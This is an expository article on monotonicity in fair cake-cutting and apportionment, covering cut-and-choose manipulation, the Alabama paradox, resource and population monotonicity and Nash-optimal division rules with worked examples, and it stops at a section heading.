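# Monotonicity in Cake-Cutting and Fair Division, and What It Implies for Misreporting

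## What is a cake-cutting problem, and what counts as a fair and truthful division?

Fair cake-cutting is the problem of dividing a good that can be cut anywhere among people who value its parts differently. The Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus posed it in the 1940s, working with his students Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster, and economists, mathematicians and computer scientists have studied it ever since. The cake can stand for a plot of land, an inheritance or a day of broadcast time. A division rule assigns each person a share based on the tastes everyone reports. People may find the result unfair, and some may find they would have done better by lying. Economists have also asked how the shares should change when the cake, the group or somebody's tastes change. Conditions on these changes are called monotonicity conditions, and there are several kinds. A rule that meets them may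 or may not also limit how much people can gain by lying.

### The cake and its value

The cake is usually an interval of the number line, from 0 to 1 or from 0 to some length $c$. Each person $i$ has a value density $v_i$, which is a nonnegative function, and the value of a piece $P$ to that person is the area under $v_i$ over $P$. Psomas (2026) writes this as $V_i(P)=\int_P v_i(x)\,dx$ in *Cutting a Cake For Human Consumption*. Because value is an area, it is additive, meaning that two pieces that do not overlap are together worth the sum of their values. A single point has no area above it and is worth nothing, so it doesn't matter who gets the exact point where the cake is cut.

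If every density is flat on each of a few slices, the whole problem fits in a small table. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2015), in *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting*, use this one, where each slice has length 1:

| | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Slice 4 | Slice 5 | Slice 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The whole cake is worth 12 to Alice and 10 to Bob. Suppose Alice gets slice 1 and Bob gets slices 4 and 5. Each person's share then has an absolute value of 6. Relative value is absolute value divided by the person's value for the whole cake, so Alice's share has a relative value of one-half and Bob's has a relative value of three-fifths.

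Many papers drop the distinction by scaling every density so that the whole cake is worth 1. This is harmless when the cake is fixed but misleading when it can grow. If the cake gains a seventh slice worth 12 to Alice and she keeps exactly what she had, her absolute value is still 6, but her relative value falls from a half to a quarter. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai therefore use absolute values to judge whether a bigger cake has made someone better or worse off, and relative values to judge whether a share is fair.

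This requires only comparing Alice with her earlier self. Comparing Alice's 6 with Bob's 6 also requires a common unit. *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting* (Segal-Halevi and Sziklai, 2017) gives the example of firms with fixed plans for a piece of land, one wanting to drill for oil and another to build housing, whose gains an outsider could estimate in money.

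### Fair and efficient divisions

A division among $n$ people is proportional if each person receives at least $1/n$ of the whole cake's value by their own valuation. It is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share to their own, meaning $V_i(X_i)\ge V_i(X_j)$ for every pair $i,j$, where $X_i$ is person $i$'s share and $V_i$ is their valuation. Both tests use only each person's own valuation of the shares, so Bob's opinion of Alice's piece doesn't affect whether Alice has a fair share.

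If a division gives out the whole cake, envy-freeness implies proportionality. Alice's values for the $n$ shares add up to her value for the whole cake, so she values at least one share at $1/n$ of the cake or more. If she envies nobody, her own share is worth at least that much to her. With two people, every proportional division is also envy-free, because someone who has at least half the cake by their own valuation cannot prefer the rest. With three people, a proportional division can still leave envy. For example, if Alice values the shares at 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and receives the first, she has a proportional share but envies the person who received the second.

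The proviso that the whole cake is allocated matters because throwing everything away also leaves nobody envious. Theorists call the freedom to discard cake free disposal. Bei, Huzhang and Suksompong, in *Truthful Fair Division without Free Disposal*, object that some goods do not allow it. For example, if hostile countries leave land unassigned, they are likely to dispute it later.

A fair division can still be wasteful. Nautilus' *All Is Not Fair in Cake Cutting and Math* describes a cake that is half chocolate and half vanilla, where Alice prefers chocolate and Bob prefers vanilla. Giving each person half of each flavour is proportional and envy-free, but both would gain if Alice took all the chocolate and Bob took all the vanilla. A division is Pareto efficient if no other division is better for someone and worse for nobody.

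Weak Pareto efficiency is a less strict condition, requiring only that no other division is strictly better for everybody at once. Suppose Alice values only chocolate and gets all of it plus half of the vanilla, while Bob values both and gets the other half of the vanilla. This division is weakly Pareto efficient because no other division is better for Alice. It is not Pareto efficient, because giving her vanilla to Bob would make him better off without making her worse off. The two conditions are equivalent if everyone values every part of the cake and can hold separate pieces, because a person who gained from a change could then give small pieces to all the others and leave everyone better off.

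All of this depends on which divisions are allowed, and above all on whether each person must get a connected piece, meaning a single interval. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai mention a building plot, where someone who wants a house can't use scattered small patches, and a meeting room that a department needs for one unbroken stretch. In such cases, a person who receives several intervals gets only the value of the best one. Requiring connected pieces can leave both people with less. For example, suppose a cake has six equal slices, each worth 2 to Alice, while Bob values the middle two at 4 each and the outer four at 1 each. If separate pieces are allowed, Bob can take the middle two slices and Alice both ends, for a value of 8 each. If Alice can use only one interval, her two ends are worth only 4 to her. The only proportional division into connected pieces cuts the cake exactly in the middle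 (either person may have either half), and each gets 6.

### Rules and protocols

A division rule takes a complete density from each person and returns a division, or a set of divisions if several are equally acceptable. In a protocol, a referee instead asks questions one at a time, and each question may depend on the answers so far. The standard framework, named after Jack Robertson and William Webb, allows two kinds of question. In an evaluate question, the referee asks how much a given interval is worth to a person. In a cut question, the referee gives a starting point and a value, and asks how far to the right the piece must run to be worth that much to the person. Psomas uses these two kinds of question to build an envy-free protocol for any number of people, with a limit on how many questions it can take.

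A rule can specify some divisions that no such protocol can find. Envy-free divisions into connected pieces exist for any number of people, but Walter Stromquist showed that no protocol in the Robertson–Webb framework can find one for three or more people, as Brânzei and Phillips (2026) recount in *Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert*. Lying is simpler to study with a rule, where a lie is just a different reported density, than with a protocol, where it is a whole pattern of false answers.

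### Cut-and-choose, and why the cutter may lie

In cut-and-choose, the oldest method for two people, one person cuts the cake in two and the other picks a piece. It can be run as a protocol with two questions, one to Alice about where her halfway point lies and one to Bob about what the left piece is worth, or as a rule that computes both answers from the densities they submit.

*Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) distinguishes the procedure from the advice on how to act in it. The procedure only requires Alice to cut the cake and Bob to choose a piece. The advice is for Alice to cut it into two pieces she values equally, and for Bob to take the one he prefers. Whoever follows the advice is guaranteed at least half the cake by their own valuation, whatever the other person does. The outcome is also Pareto efficient among divisions with a single cut, as long as both people put some value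 on every slice. It may not be efficient if more cuts are allowed. On the six-slice cake above, Alice cuts in the middle and each person gets 6, but two cuts could have given them 8 each.

Suppose a cake runs from 0 to 1, with chocolate on the left half and vanilla on the right. Alice likes both equally, so her density is 1 throughout. Bob gets 80% of his value from the chocolate, so his density is 1.6 on the left and 0.4 on the right. Alice follows the advice and cuts at 0.5. Bob takes the chocolate, worth 0.8 to him, and Alice gets the vanilla, worth 0.5 to her. An honest cutter always gets exactly half the value by her own measure, and any surplus goes to the chooser. But University of Northern Iowa's *Two person fair division* notes that a cutter who knows the chooser's tastes has the advantage.

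Bob is indifferent between the two pieces if Alice cuts at 0.3125, because a stretch of chocolate of that length is worth $1.6\times 0.3125=0.5$ to him, half the cake's value. Alice instead cuts slightly beyond that point, at 0.32. The left piece is now worth 0.512 to Bob and the right piece 0.488, so he takes the left, and Alice gets 0.68 of the cake instead of 0.5. By moving the cut closer to 0.3125, she can get as close as she likes to 0.6875. Bob still gets slightly more than his proportional share.

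Brânzei and Phillips call the most a fully informed cutter can secure her Stackelberg value, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. When she gets it, the chooser receives exactly half the cake by his own valuation. The cutter's gain can be much larger than in the chocolate case. Bei and colleagues give the example of a chooser who cares only about the leftmost quarter of the cake. A cutter who values all of it equally can cut at the quarter mark and keep three-quarters. If the chooser values his quarter evenly, she can instead cut just past the one-eighth mark. He will still choose the left piece, leaving her almost seven-eighths. If the part he wants is in the middle, she can make two cuts, offer him the middle and keep both ends.

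Alice needs to know Bob's tastes to do this. If she cuts at 0.32 and Bob turns out to prefer vanilla, he takes the right-hand piece and she is left with 0.32. A cutter who doesn't know the other person's tastes therefore has good reason to cut evenly, and Brânzei and Phillips agree that private tastes give her reason to be honest in a single round. They mainly study what happens when the same two people divide an identical cake repeatedly, so that Bob's choices reveal his tastes. If he takes the better piece every time, and Alice may make some fixed number of cuts (two or more), she can limit her total shortfall from the Stackelberg value over $T$ rounds to growing about as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, so her average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

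In the rule version Alice gets her cut at 0.32 by submitting a density that puts half of her value to the left of 0.32. She poses, in other words, as a chocolate lover with tastes very close to Bob's. A rule is strategy-proof, or truthful, if no misreport ever gives a person a better share than the truth, whatever the others report. Writing $M_i$ for the share that the rule gives person $i$, $v_i$ for that person's true density and $v_{-i}$ for everyone else's reports, the condition is

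$$V_i\big(M_i(v_i,v_{-i})\big)\;\ge\; V_i\big(M_i(v_i',v_{-i})\big)\quad\text{for every false report } v_i' \text{ and every } v_{-i}.$$

Cut-and-choose passes this test for Bob, since Alice's report has already fixed the two pieces and a false report could only get him the worse one. It fails for Alice, who is assured of half the cake if she reports honestly but can sometimes get more by misreporting. Her guarantee is therefore weaker than strategy-proofness. Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, explains that strategy-proofness is attractive because people need to know only their own preferences to work out what to report. It is easy to achieve alone but difficult to combine with fairness. For example, a rule that gives Alice the whole cake regardless of what anybody reports is strategy-proof, but it leaves Bob with nothing.

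### Two meanings of "peak"

A full density is a lot to report, and in many problems people report only a peak. "Peak" has two meanings in this literature, and they lead to different theories.

In one of them the peak is an ideal amount. Sprumont considers a group that must supply a fixed total of labour, with pay in proportion to effort. Bergantiños, Massó and Neme (2013), in *The Division Problem under Constraints*, describe the same situation with a fixed wage. Each extra hour earns the same money but uses up leisure, so each person has an ideal number of hours. Suppose three colleagues must cover exactly 100 hours a week, and their ideals are 20, 30 and 40. The ideals add up to 90, so somebody has to work more than they want. The hours are all alike, so only the amount matters. Preferences are single-peaked, meaning that on either side of the ideal, amounts further away are worse. The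 colleague whose ideal is 30 prefers 35 hours to 40. The peak alone does not determine whether 25 hours are better than 40, because those amounts lie on opposite sides of it, and two people with the same peak may disagree.

In the other meaning the peak is a favourite location. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai have Alice and Bob divide a river bank that runs from 0 to 5, where Bob likes the land around the point 3.5. His density is

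$$v_B(x)=\frac{12}{16\,(x-3.5)^2+1},$$

which is 12 at his favourite spot, 2.4 half a unit away and about 0.7 a full unit away. The stretch from 3 to 4 is a fifth of the bank and holds roughly three-quarters of its value to him. Bhardwaj, Kumar and Ortega (2020), in *Fairness and Efficiency in Cake-Cutting with Single-Peaked Preferences*, work with a simpler, tent-shaped density. It falls in a straight line on both sides of the peak location $p_i$ and stops at zero: $v_i(x)=\max\{0,\;v_i(p_i)-k_i|x-p_i|\}$, where $k_i$ is the steepness of the slope.

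The two models are easy to confuse because both have hill-shaped graphs, but the height measures different things. In the working-hours model, the height is a person's satisfaction with their total hours. Satisfaction falls past the ideal, so the person would pay to be rid of the last few hours. In the river-bank model, the height is the value of one more metre at that spot, and the value of a piece is the sum over all its metres. A metre far from the peak is worth little, but never less than nothing, so a person with a favourite location is never worse off with more cake. Even the remote stretch from 0 to 1 adds about 0.09 to Bob's total.

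Envy-freeness makes sense in both settings, but proportionality, in the sense of $1/n$ of the value of the whole, has no obvious meaning for working hours, where doing all 100 hours alone might be the worst outcome. For the colleagues, efficiency in Sprumont's formulation requires that nobody gets more than their ideal when the ideals add up to more than the total, and that nobody gets less than their ideal when they add up to less. On the river bank, no share is too large for its owner, but a division is inefficient if, for example, someone gets land that they don't value and a neighbour does.

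## What does monotonicity require when the cake, the group or a valuation changes?

Proportionality, envy-freeness and Pareto efficiency each apply to a single division of a single cake. Thomson's *Fair Allocation Rules* (2007) separates such requirements from "relational" ones, which compare a rule's outcomes in two different problems. Monotonicity conditions are relational. To check one, we apply the same rule before and after a change and see who has gained and who has lost.

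### Two paradoxes

Economists took up these conditions partly because of the throw-away paradox, which Robert Aumann and Bezalel Peleg described in 1974. Alice owns 20 units of one good and Bob owns 10 units of another. They have the same tastes and trade at market prices. Because Alice's good is more plentiful, eight units of it buy one unit of Bob's. She sells 16 units for 2 and ends up with 4 units of her own good and 2 of his. If she throws away half of her good before the market opens, it becomes scarcer and the two goods trade one for one. She then ends up with 5 units of each, which is more of both goods than if she had kept everything. Bob also ends up with 5 of each, instead of 16 units of Alice's good and 8 of his own. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai compare this to farmers who burn crops to raise the price.

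The other paradox comes from the United States Congress, which in the nineteenth century used Alexander Hamilton's method to allocate whole seats among the states. A state's quota is its share of the population multiplied by the number of seats. Each state first gets its quota rounded down, and the remaining seats go to the states whose quotas have the largest fractional parts. After the 1880 census, the chief clerk of the Census Office calculated the result for every House size from 275 to 350. Caulfield's *Apportioning Representatives in the United States Congress* reports that Alabama would have had 8 seats in a House of 299 but only 7 in a House of 300. According to History News Network, Illinois and Texas would each have gained a seat.

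Three states are enough to reproduce the effect:

| | Population | Quota (10 seats) | Seats | Quota (11 seats) | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 6 | 4.29 | 4 | 4.71 | 5 |
| State B | 6 | 4.29 | 4 | 4.71 | 5 |
| State C | 2 | 1.43 | 2 | 1.57 | 1 |

With either ten or eleven seats, rounding the quotas down allocates nine. With ten, state C has the largest fraction and gets the spare seat. An eleventh seat raises the big states' quotas by more than C's, so their fractions overtake C's and they get both spare seats.

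Congress stopped using Hamilton's method after the 1900 census. The method now in use, Huntington–Hill, avoids the Alabama paradox, but it can give a state fewer seats than its quota rounded down or more than its quota rounded up. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai see the change as indirect evidence that people care about monotonicity as much as about proportionality. The evidence is weak, because the legislators had their own seats to protect. Caulfield notes that Congress set the House at 386 seats so that no state would lose one. A committee chairman who disliked Colorado's Populists had proposed 357, the only size between 350 and 400 at which Colorado would have lost a seat.

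*Quota and population monotonicity across house sizes are incompatible for apportionment* (2026) proves, however, that even with only four states, no method can always keep every state within one seat of its quota and also be population monotone. In apportionment, "population" means the number of inhabitants, and population monotonicity requires that a state whose population has not fallen never lose a seat while a state whose population has not risen gains one. This rules out the Alabama paradox, because the condition still applies when all populations stay the same and only the House grows.

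### When the cake or the group changes

Suppose a rule chooses the division $X$ for a cake $[0,c]$ and the division $Y$ for a larger cake $[0,c']$, with the same people and the same densities. Resource monotonicity requires

$$V_i(Y_i)\ge V_i(X_i)\quad\text{for every person } i,$$

where the values are absolute. If three people share a uniform field equally and it grows from 6 hectares to 9, each goes from 2 hectares to 3 and the condition holds.

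Population monotonicity concerns what happens when the cake stays the same and the group grows from $N'$ to $N$. If $X$ is the division for $N'$ and $Y$ the division for $N$, nobody in $N'$ may gain, so $V_i(Y_i)\le V_i(X_i)$ for everyone in $N'$. For example, when a fourth heir joins three others who share 12 hectares equally, each of the three drops from 4 hectares to 3. Equivalently, nobody who stays should lose when somebody leaves and gives up their share.

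Both conditions are older than their use in cake-cutting. *Historical claims problems* (2025), which is about dividing a sum too small to meet everyone's claims, traces the population condition to Thomson in 1983 and the resource condition to John Roemer in 1986.

Rules that return several acceptable divisions need a more careful definition, because some of the new divisions may be better for everyone than the old one while others are not. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai split each condition in two:

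- **Upward resource monotonicity:** for every division chosen for the smaller cake, the rule also chooses some division of the larger cake that leaves nobody worse off.
- **Downward resource monotonicity:** for every division chosen for the larger cake, the rule also chooses some division of the smaller cake that leaves nobody better off.
- **Upward population monotonicity:** for every division chosen for the smaller group, the rule also chooses some division for the larger group that leaves none of the original members better off.
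- **Downward population monotonicity:** for every division chosen for the larger group, the rule also chooses some division for the smaller group that leaves none of its members worse off.

A rule is resource-monotonic or population-monotonic if it passes in both directions, but some rules pass in only one. Suppose Alice and Bob value a cake by its length. A rule splits a cake of length 2 equally, but for a cake of length 4 it allows either an equal split or giving everything to Alice. When the cake grows from 2 to 4, the equal split makes both people better off, so the rule passes the upward test. But if Alice has all of the larger cake and it shrinks to length 2, the rule allows only the equal split. Bob then gains even though there is less cake, so the rule fails the downward test.

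Thomson's version is stricter. Every division chosen for the larger cake must be at least as good for everyone as every division chosen for the smaller one. His definition also covers two cakes of the same size, so the requirement applies in both directions between any two divisions chosen for the same cake, and everyone must be indifferent between them. A rule with this property is called essentially single-valued.

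Segal-Halevi and Sziklai defend their weaker version by arguing that only one division will be carried out, so the person in charge can pick one that respects monotonicity. This works only if that person knows the previous division. For essentially single-valued rules, such as the Nash-optimal rule, the upward, downward and strict versions are equivalent. The weaker definition also makes impossibility results stronger, because a rule that fails it must fail Thomson's version too.

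### Why cut-and-choose fails

Segal-Halevi and Sziklai show that cut-and-choose is not resource-monotonic, using the earlier river bank example in which Bob's favourite location is 3.5. Alice prefers land further east, with a density of $2x+7$, so she values the stretch from 0 to $x$ at $x^2+7x$.

Alice values the part of a bank from 0 to $x$ at $x^2+7x$. When the bank runs from 0 to 5, the whole is worth 60 to her, so she cuts at 3, where the left piece is worth 30. Bob takes the right piece, which contains his favourite spot and is worth about 7.5 to him. When the bank grows to 6, the whole is worth 78 to Alice, so she solves $x^2+7x=39$ and cuts near 3.66. The left piece is now worth about 6.2 to Bob and the right piece about 2.7. (The paper rounds the cut to 3.65 and reports 6.11 for the left piece.) Bob takes the left piece, which is worth less to him than his share of the smaller bank.

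The extra land is worth 18 to Alice but only about 0.2 to Bob. It moves her halfway point east, past Bob's favourite spot, and the cut now runs through the land he values most. Alice's share rises from 30 to 39. Bob still has about 70% of the bank's value by his own measure, so the division is proportional and envy-free, but he would have been better off without the new land.

Bob can end up worse off even when he values the added part. In another of their examples, Alice values each of four slices at 1, while Bob values them at 1, 1, 3 and 3. Alice cuts in the middle and Bob takes the right half, which is worth 6 to him. Then a fifth slice is added, which both value at 2. Alice now cuts after the third slice, and either piece is worth 5 to Bob.

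This small cake also disposes of several other classic protocols, since with two people they give the same divisions on it. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai found that every classic protocol they examined fails:

| Protocol | How it works | When the cake grows | When the group changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-and-choose | One person cuts, the other chooses | Fails | Only for two people |
| Banach–Knaster | One person cuts a piece, the others may trim it in turn, and the last to trim it keeps it | Fails | Fails |
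| Dubins–Spanier | A knife moves along the cake until someone calls "stop" and takes the piece to its left | Fails | Fails |
| Even–Paz | Everyone marks a halfway point, and the group splits in two around the middle of the marks | Fails | Fails |
| Fink | Everyone cuts their share into equal parts, and a newcomer picks one part from each | Fails | Passes if the newcomer comes last, fails if someone leaves |
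| Selfridge–Conway | One person cuts, another trims the best piece, and a third chooses first | Fails | Only for three people |

Attila Tasnádi's more recent recursive version of cut-and-choose also fails when the cake grows.

Perhaps more surprisingly, a participant can also get less when someone else leaves. In one example of the moving-knife protocol, Carl values the whole cake at 60. Alice calls "stop" first and Bob second, so Carl, as the last one left, gets everything that remains, worth 40 to him. If Bob is absent, Carl calls first, when the piece to the left of the knife is worth half the cake to him, and gets exactly 30.

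Fink's protocol has a different problem, which is that someone can end up with less after another person leaves. Suppose Alice cuts and Bob chooses a piece that contains everything he values, worth 12 to him. When Carl joins, Carl takes one of three equal parts of Bob's piece, and Bob keeps 8. If Alice then leaves and Bob and Carl start again with cut-and-choose, Bob gets only 6, because their valuations are proportional.

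### The replacement principle

Resource and population monotonicity are both cases of what Thomson calls the replacement principle. When something in the problem changes and no one in a group is responsible for the change, either everyone in the group should end up at least as well off as before, or everyone should end up at most as well off. The principle doesn't apply to someone who caused the change. If Alice drained a marsh to make the field bigger, for example, she may deserve more of the gain than the others.

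The principle alone doesn't determine whether people should gain or lose, but efficiency often does. When the cake grows, the old division is still possible, with the extra cake added to somebody's share. A new division that left everybody worse off would therefore be inefficient, so nobody can lose under an efficient rule that satisfies the principle. This is resource monotonicity. The same argument gives population monotonicity when somebody leaves the group.

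Some changes are neither clearly better nor clearly worse, such as replacing a 7-hectare field in the north with a 7-hectare field in the south when people's tastes differ. The principle still applies, and requires that the replacement make everyone better off or everyone worse off.

The replacement principle also fits a case that the two monotonicity conditions cover less neatly. When Oklahoma became a state in 1907, the House grew from 386 to 391 seats to give it the five it was due. Caulfield reports that New York would have lost a seat to Maine if Hamilton's method had still been in force. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai class this as a failure of population monotonicity, although the number of seats changed as well as the number of states. The replacement principle forbids this outcome because neither New York nor Maine was responsible for the change, yet one would have gained while the other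 lost.

### When a valuation changes

If one person's tastes change, separate conditions govern what happens to that person's share, what happens to everyone else, and whether the old division is still acceptable.

Own-peak monotonicity concerns the person whose report changed. If the peak is an ideal amount, and $x_i(p_i,p_{-i})$ is the amount person $i$ receives when they report $p_i$ and the others report $p_{-i}$, the condition is

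$$p_i'>p_i\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x_i(p_i',p_{-i})\ge x_i(p_i,p_{-i}).$$

Own-peak monotonicity is simplest to apply when a person's share depends only on the peak of their own report, and not on the rest of it. *Not obviously manipulable allotment rules* (2023) calls this property own-peak-only, which means that a person's amount stays the same if they switch to another preference with the same peak. Any strategy-proof rule that uses only the peaks is own-peak monotone.

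Take the three colleagues who must cover 100 hours, with ideals of 20 for Alice, 30 for Bob and 40 for Carl. Suppose a rule divides the hours in proportion to the reported ideals. As Alice's report rises, the hours change like this:

| Alice's reported ideal | Alice's hours | Bob's hours | Carl's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22.2 | 33.3 | 44.4 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| 60 | 46.2 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

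Alice's hours go up each time, so the rule passes. If the peak is instead a favourite location and each person gets an interval, moving a person's reported peak to the right must never move either end of their interval to the left. Suppose a rule cuts the cake halfway between two reported peaks and gives each person the side with their own peak. If Alice reports 0.2 and Bob 0.8, she gets the interval from 0 to 0.5. If she reports 0.4 instead, she gets the interval from 0 to 0.6, so the right end moves right and the left end stays at 0.

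Preference-replacement solidarity requires that when one person's preferences change, the others all end up at least as well off as before or all end up no better off. Thomson (1999), in *Welfare-domination under preference-replacement*, points out that this restricts nothing with fewer than three people, because there must be at least two others to compare.

The proportional rule for working hours fails this test even though it is own-peak monotone. A rise in Alice's ideal from 20 to 30 hours causes no problem, because Bob and Carl both move to their ideal hours. But if her ideal rises to 60 instead, Bob goes from 33.3 hours, slightly more than he wants, to 23.1, which is too few. Carl likewise goes from 44.4 to 30.8. If Bob hates overwork and Carl needs the money, this change may help Bob and hurt Carl.

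Thomson shows that the same problem affects every efficient rule that depends only on the ideal amounts and treats people with the same preferences alike. In all his counterexamples, as here, the change turns a surplus of hours into a shortage or the reverse. He therefore proposes a one-sided version of the requirement, which applies only when no such reversal occurs. The proportional rule satisfies this version.

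Solidarity can fail on a cake because moving one person's piece can shrink one neighbour's piece and enlarge the other's. Suppose Alice has a holiday flat for June, Bob for July and Carl for August. If Bob comes to prefer late June and the rule moves his interval earlier, Alice loses days and Carl gains them. Thomson proves that when three or more people divide a period of time into single intervals, no envy-free rule satisfies preference-replacement solidarity. His theorem allows any continuous preferences under which an interval is better than any shorter interval inside it. This class is wider than preferences given by a value density, so the theorem doesn't by itself rule out such a rule for the standard cake.

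He also shows how solidarity about tastes can follow from solidarity about the cake if the rule is consistent. A rule is consistent if, when some people leave with their shares, it gives those who remain the same shares as before. (In population monotonicity, the people who leave give up their shares.) Suppose Alice's tastes change, and she leaves with her share both before and after the change. In each case, consistency gives Bob and Carl the same shares as when she was present. Their tastes haven't changed, so only the stretch of cake they divide is different. If the rule makes people gain or lose together whenever one cake replaces another, Bob and Carl must therefore gain or lose together when Alice's tastes change. Resource monotonicity isn't enough for this argument, because the new stretch may be neither larger nor smaller than the old one.

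Maskin monotonicity, named after the economist Eric Maskin, is about the division itself. Suppose a rule chooses the division $X$, and then valuations change from $V_i$ to $V_i'$ in such a way that, for every person $i$ and every other possible division $Y$,

$$V_i(X_i)\ge V_i(Y_i)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad V_i'(X_i)\ge V_i'(Y_i).$$

If each person's share in $X$ is still at least as good, by their new valuation, as everything it was at least as good as before, the rule must still choose $X$. Thomson prefers the name "invariance under monotonic transformations" and classes conditions of this type under robustness, separate from solidarity. Maskin showed that this condition is critical to whether a group can reach a rule's choices through a game.

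Cut-and-choose also fails this test. In the earlier example, Alice cuts the half-chocolate, half-vanilla cake in the middle, and Bob takes the chocolate. Suppose Alice comes to like vanilla more, so that her density is 0.5 on the chocolate and 1.5 on the vanilla. Her vanilla half rises in value from 0.5 to 0.75, and she still prefers it to every piece she preferred it to before, so Maskin monotonicity requires the same division. But the point that halves the cake's value for her moves to two-thirds of the way along, so she cuts there, and Bob takes all the chocolate and a third of the vanilla. She loses part of her share because she likes it more, and she would have kept it all by reporting her old tastes.

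The rule that returns every envy-free division satisfies Maskin monotonicity. If Alice did not prefer Bob's piece to her own before her valuation changed, and the change did not lower her piece relative to any alternative in her ranking, she still does not prefer Bob's piece.

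## Which rules are monotone when a person may receive several separate pieces?

None of the classic protocols is resource-monotonic. The resource-monotonic rules instead choose, from all possible divisions, one that maximizes some overall measure of people's values. The most successful is the Nash-optimal rule, which picks a division with the largest product of people's values. It is named after John Nash, who used such a product in a 1950 paper on bargaining.

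The cake below starts with two parts and later gains a third. Each part is uniform, so half of a part is worth half as much as the whole part. Both people report honestly.

| | Left part | Right part | Added part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

Before the cake grows, Bob gets the whole right part because Alice values it at zero. If Alice gets a fraction $a$ of the left part, her value is $a$ and Bob's is $1-0.8a$. The product $a(1-0.8a)$ is largest at $a=0.625$, so Alice gets 62.5% of the left part. Her value is then 0.625 and Bob's is 0.5.

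When the third part is added, Alice gets all of it, and the product becomes $(a+0.5)(1-0.8a)$. This is largest at $a=0.375$. Alice therefore gives Bob a quarter of the left part, and their values rise to 0.875 and 0.7. Bob gains even though the third part is worth nothing to him.

The rule also works as it should when the group grows. Suppose Carl joins Alice and Bob on the original cake and values only the right part, at 1. Carl gets the right part, and Alice and Bob split the left part equally, which is worth 0.5 to Alice and 0.4 to Bob. Both are worse off than before, even though Carl wants nothing that Alice had.

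### Maximising a sum

Segal-Halevi and Sziklai place the Nash-optimal rule in a larger family. Take an increasing function $w$ and choose a division $X$ that maximises

$$w(V_1(X_1))+w(V_2(X_2))+\dots+w(V_n(X_n)).$$

They require $w$ to be smooth (twice continuously differentiable) and not to depend on the number of people. Each $w$ gives two rules, one using absolute values and the other relative values. Setting $w(v)=v$ gives the utilitarian rules, which maximise the sum of the values. Setting $w(v)=\ln v$ gives the Nash-optimal rule, because maximising the sum of the logarithms also maximises the product of the values.

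All these rules are Pareto efficient, since a division that helped someone and hurt nobody would have a larger sum. Their other properties depend on the shape of $w$. The function is concave if giving an extra unit of value to someone who has more never adds more to the sum than giving it to someone who has less, and strictly concave if it always adds less.

If $w$ is strictly concave, the rule is essentially single-valued. Suppose it chose two divisions that at least one person valued differently. Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier proved in 1961 that some third division gives each person the average of their two values. By strict concavity, that division has a larger sum than either of the others, so the rule couldn't have chosen them.

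### Why concavity gives monotonicity

Segal-Halevi and Sziklai prove that a rule of this kind, applied to absolute values, is resource-monotonic if and only if $w$ is concave.

The function $w(v)=v^2$ shows what goes wrong without concavity. It favours people who are already well off, so a part that two people both want goes entirely to one of them. On the original cake, giving Alice the whole left part yields a sum of $1^2+0.2^2=1.04$, while giving it to Bob yields $0^2+1^2=1$, so Alice gets it. Now suppose the cake gains a part worth 0.5 to Bob alone, instead of the part that Alice likes. Leaving the left part with Alice yields $1^2+0.7^2=1.49$, but moving it to Bob yields $1.5^2=2.25$, so Alice's value falls from 1 to 0 because the cake has grown. The general proof builds a similar cake for any $w$ with a convex stretch.

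The other direction uses an exchange argument. Suppose the cake grows and the rule picks a division in which somebody is worse off than before. Some loser must have given up cake to a person who did not lose. Otherwise the losers would together still hold all their old cake and could return to their old shares without making anyone else worse off, so the new division would be inefficient.

So suppose that Bob has lost and that he ceded a slice to Alice, who has gained. Hand part of the slice back to him. The returned part should be small enough that Bob still ends up no better off than on the old cake, and Alice no worse off. Let it be worth $h_A$ to Alice and $h_B$ to Bob. Write $x_A$ and $x_B$ for their values on the old cake, and $y_A$ and $y_B$ for their values on the new one before the slice goes back. Then

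$$\begin{aligned} w(y_B+h_B)-w(y_B)&\ge w(x_B)-w(x_B-h_B)\\ &\ge w(x_A+h_A)-w(x_A)\\ &\ge w(y_A)-w(y_A-h_A). \end{aligned}$$

The first inequality holds because Bob is poorer than he used to be, so by concavity gaining the slice now adds at least as much to his term as losing it would have taken away then. The second holds because the old division was optimal, so moving the slice from Bob to Alice on the old cake could not have raised the sum. The third holds because Alice is richer than she used to be, so the slice adds no more to her term now than it would have then. The first expression is what the sum gains when Bob gets the slice back, and the last is what it loses when Alice gives it up, so returning the slice doesn't lower the sum.

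A numerical example with $w=\ln$ illustrates the argument. After the cake gains the part Alice likes, a proposal to give her 75% of the left part would bring her value to 1.25 and lower Bob's from 0.5 to 0.4. Half of what Bob would give up is a sixteenth of the left part, worth 0.0625 to Alice and 0.05 to Bob.

| Move | Change in the logarithm |
|---|---|
| Bob gets the slice back on the new cake (0.4 to 0.45) | +0.118 |
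| Bob gives up the slice on the old cake (0.5 to 0.45) | −0.105 |
| Alice gets the slice on the old cake (0.625 to 0.6875) | +0.095 |
| Alice gives up the slice on the new cake (1.25 to 1.1875) | −0.051 |

Handing the slice back raises the sum by about 0.067, so the proposed division was not optimal. When $w$ is strictly concave, handing back a thin enough slice always raises the sum, even if Alice's value has stayed the same, so no optimal division can contain a loser. If $w$ has straight stretches, handing the slice back may leave the sum unchanged. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai then repeat the step until no loser has ceded anything to a gainer, which produces an equally good division without losers. They use the same argument in reverse for a cake that shrinks.

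The argument relies on a theorem by Walter Stromquist and Douglas Woodall, which guarantees a slice that both people value at the right fraction of the ceded cake. That slice may consist of several intervals, so the proof doesn't apply when each piece must be connected.

Population monotonicity follows in nearly the same way. When someone leaves, their share is in effect added to the cake the others already hold. Concavity is enough here for relative values too, because the whole cake, and so each person's value for it, stays the same. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai don't know whether concavity is also necessary in this case.

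### Why proportionality needs more

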